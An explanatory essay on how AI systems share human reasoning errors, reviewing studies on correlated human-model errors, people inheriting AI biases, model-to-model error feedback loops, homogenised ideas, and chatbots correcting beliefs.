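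In 1850, most doctors blamed cholera on bad air. A model trained on everything published by then would have learned of John Snow's 1849 theory that the disease spread through water, but also that few doctors agreed with him. Thinking for longer might not have shown it who was right. Settling the question took new evidence, such as the deaths Snow traced to a London water pump in 1854.

People can find some shared errors without new evidence, because the errors contradict other things they believe. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Adding up the prices shows the mistake, since the total would be $1.20. A model could look for contradictions like this across far more writing than any person could read.

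Errors are much harder to find when they fit everything else people believe. If nearly everyone were wrong about how much animal suffering matters, no experiment or proof checker would reveal it. Most of the people who rate a model's answers and test it for bias would think the right answer was mistaken.

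## Relying on a system that shares one's errors

People who ask an AI about a decision often want a second opinion as well as an answer. An investor who thinks a share must recover because it has fallen five days running may ask a chatbot whether to buy more. If the chatbot learned the same fallacy from human writing, it will agree, and she will feel surer than before. The evidence about users and the evidence about models combine into a general argument:

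1. People often accept an AI's answer without examining it.
2. AI makes some of the same mistakes as its users.
3. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the answer looks right to the person and the AI's agreement seems to confirm it.
4. So people who delegate thinking to AI will miss errors they were counting on it to catch.

Premise 1 is often but not always true. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, but followed fewer when they had rewards and feedback. The argument doesn't depend much on this premise, because examining an answer helps little if one's own intuition is wrong in the same way. Fabio and colleagues' pretest participants judged every answer themselves and still accepted many of the tempting wrong ones.

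### What agreement is worth

Suppose a person gets 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong and an AI gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 2% of the questions (0.2 × 0.1). If the AI errs only on questions the person also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 10%.

| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | AI errs only where the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
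| Only the AI right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 11.1% |

If a person and an AI make errors independently, their agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. But if the AI errs only where the person does, the answers they agree on are wrong slightly more often than the AI's answers overall. The person could catch 8 of the AI's 10 errors when the errors are independent, but none when the person makes the same ones.

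Even in the second case, a person who always deferred to the AI would get 90 questions right instead of 80, and would have got the other ten wrong without it anyway. Shared errors do harm when the AI's agreement makes people more confident in a mistake, or leads them to skip a better check, such as asking a colleague or looking up the figures.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the error rates are *p* and *q*, and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the share of questions on which both are wrong is

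*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

For error rates of 20% and 10%, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12*r*. The correlation can't exceed about 0.67 here, because at that value the person already shares all of the AI's errors.

Premise 3 is weaker for questions with many possible answers. A person and an AI can both be wrong but give different answers, and the disagreement shows that at least one of them has made a mistake.

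### How often people and models err together

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They combined three people's answers to each question and compared the result with that of Anthropic's model Sonnet. The combined human answers were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet's 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

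On a subset of the questions, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. If the correlation were the same for the person and AI in the example above, both would be wrong on about 7% of questions, and about 8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini were more strongly correlated, at 0.60, so people were a better check on either model than the other model was.

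These figures probably don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose tasks on which models make many mistakes. Some of the correlation may also arise because some questions are harder for both the person and the AI, rather than because they share a bias. Suppose that half of the 100 questions in the example are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and that on the hard half the person errs 40% of the time and the AI 20%, independently. Both will be wrong on 4 questions instead of 2, even though they have no bias in common.

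Evidence of a shared bias is stronger when the same detail of a question misleads both people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in everyday reasoning problems was enough to make both people and models more or less accurate. The models also tended to make the same mistakes as one another.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated in forecasting too. Telling a language model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. They also proved, for a simple model of forecasting, that shared errors matter most to someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. If the errors are independent or tend to go in opposite directions, and the AI is known to have at least some skill, giving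 its forecast a little weight is guaranteed to help. The more positively correlated the errors are, the better the AI or the worse the person must be for that guarantee to hold.

AI systems do not always share people's errors, though. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The pair and the expert majority were wrong on the same 22.5% of pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. With so few pitches, the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

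### Is a second model a good check?

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent that second opinion would be by comparing 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could often choose the same one without having learned it from the same text.

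Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a second one may still be worth asking. But because their errors overlap, agreement between two good models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if they made mistakes independently.

Choosing models from different families may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true, and inferred their verdicts from their internal activity as well as their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, errors were less correlated between families (0.26) than within them (0.36). Yet pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, only slightly less often than pairs from the same family (9.8%). With another method, pairs from different families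 did slightly worse. Lower correlation may not help because the number of shared errors also depends on how often each model is wrong, as the formula above shows.

### Asking the AI first

People who look at an AI's answer before forming their own view can also come to share its errors. In one part of Shi and colleagues' study, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short argument for it. Their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%, compared with 62.5% without help). But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers did not design this part to test cause and effect, so the help may not explain the whole drop.

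Sometimes Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was also on the list. People choosing from the list then picked the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, worse than chance. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. More likely, the wrong answers or the arguments for them also seemed convincing to people, as premise 3 predicts.

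People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can tell whether the two disagree. This keeps their judgement independent at first, but it may not protect them over many questions if they gradually adopt the AI's mistakes.

### Learning a machine's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a biased system's errors after they stop receiving its recommendations. Participants looked at pictures of imaginary tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and were asked to decide by a simple rule whether each patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease. Some participants also saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI. These were right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark and 60% light cells.

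In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people who had the AI's help misjudged 35% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the people who had used it still misjudged 18% of samples of this kind, compared with 5% for those who had not. The people who had used the AI also tended to follow its bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither the rule nor the AI had given an answer.

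In a third experiment, with 197 people, practising alone first did not protect them. Those who started alone misjudged 7% of these samples, then 37% once they had the AI. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% with it, then 33% without it. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

Because Vicente and Matute assigned people at random and tested them without AI, these results show a negative skilling effect. But participants had learned the task only minutes earlier and were tested right after losing the AI. They may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or just needed time to start looking carefully again.

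Warnings reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants that AI can be biased and make mistakes. When they no longer had the AI, these participants made its characteristic error about half as often as unwarned participants. In another experiment, warned participants who had an AI still made more errors than participants who had none.

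An AI can also amplify a bias it learned from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it labelled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

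A new group of people practised alone until they answered "more sad" about half the time. They then judged more sets, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. By the last round, 61% of their initial answers were "more sad". People who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the 3-point tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "sad" every time, because the more common answer was always its best prediction. A language model that always picks the most likely piece of text exaggerates a majority error for the same reason.

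Only one of these experiments used generative AI. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. Participants were asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces. They chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase. The researchers tested people shortly after they saw the images, so the effect may not last.

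None of the experiments used a chatbot. A chatbot could have more influence because it gives reasons, or less because its mistakes vary more and people can question them.

### When AI's text trains the next AI

People publish text that AI helped them write, and developers may train new models on it, so one model's errors could be passed on to the next. Suppose 70% of the text about some puzzle gives the wrong answer, and a model exaggerates this to 84%, as in the earlier example with a temperature of 0.5. If half of the next model's training text comes from people, who are still wrong 70% of the time, and half from the first model, 77% of it will be wrong. Further rounds raise this share to 81% and then 82%, and it levels off at about 83%. If all the training text came from models, the share would soon approach 100%.

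In this example, people who still think for themselves limit the error. If they learn the error from the models, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, they will no longer limit it. But the loop amplifies whichever answer is most common, so it would spread the right answer if most people started with it. Developers can interrupt the loop by filtering the training text or rewarding models for answers that pass a check.

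Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output can deteriorate, losing rare material first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that keeping the original human text in the training data alongside the model-generated text could prevent this. Neither group measured whether human reasoning errors grow from one model to the next.

Jolakoski and colleagues constructed a mathematical model of a related loop between human and machine ability. It divides human ability into reasoning about new problems, *X*, and accumulated knowledge, *Y*. In simplified notation, these change over time as follows:

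rate of change of *X* = *a* − *bX* + *cY*

rate of change of *Y* = *d* − *eY* + *fX*

Each ability tends to fade (*b* and *e*) but supports the other (*c* and *f*). Without AI, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105, on a scale like that of an IQ test. AI changes the strength of these four effects. Its influence starts small, rises steeply as AI approaches human ability, and then levels off. In turn, how capable AI can become depends partly on *X* and *Y*.

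The outcome depends on which effects AI strengthens or weakens. Suppose it makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. Reasoning and knowledge both fall if the harm is proportionally larger than the benefit, and both rise if the benefit is more than 1.89 times the harm. In between, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. If AI instead severely weakens how much reasoning contributes to knowledge, the stable state can disappear, so that both keep declining instead of settling at a lower level.

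Almost nothing in this model comes from measurements of people using AI. The researchers based AI's starting ability on benchmark scores, chose the human figures to resemble normal ageing, and varied the size and direction of AI's effects. Their results therefore show which assumptions would lead to decline, but not how likely it is. The model also represents only ability, so it can't show whether people and AI would come to share more errors.

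### Do people's ideas become more alike?

AI can make people's work more alike even when it makes each person's work better. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but these stories were also more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that people wrote less varied essays with a model trained on human feedback, but not with a model without that training. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows the range of a model's answers.

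Denton and colleagues cite several other studies in which AI encouraged people to converge on common ideas. They also mention that researchers speculate that people who get answers on demand may contribute less to shared knowledge, which would leave both people and future models less to learn from.

A majority can be far more accurate than its individual members only if they make different mistakes. If they all copy the same chatbot, the majority is right exactly as often as the chatbot. Similar ideas aren't necessarily worse, though, and people lose nothing important by converging on the right answer.

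Using different chatbots would restore only some of this variety. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but any whom the models all misjudged in the same way would have been rejected by every firm.

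### When AI corrects people

An AI whose errors differ from the user's can be a useful check. Sonnet was right on 15.5% of Shi and colleagues' questions where the group of three people was wrong. People can also learn from an accurate system. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. They gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they were not copying it.

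The best-known evidence that chatbots can weaken belief in conspiracy theories comes from an experiment with 2,190 Americans that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. People who discussed an unrelated subject showed no comparable change.

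In follow-up work, the same researchers found that the conversations worked mainly because the chatbot offered facts and evidence, which should support true conclusions better than false ones. But Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that when they told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories, it could increase belief in them about as much as it could otherwise reduce it. A chatbot's ability to change minds is therefore a benefit only when it argues for what is true.

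Conspiracy theories are also a favourable case for AI, because most of the text that models learn from contradicts them. A model is poorly placed to correct a belief that nearly everyone who wrote its training text held.

Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this method detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that pairs of models had both accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model in the pair had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.
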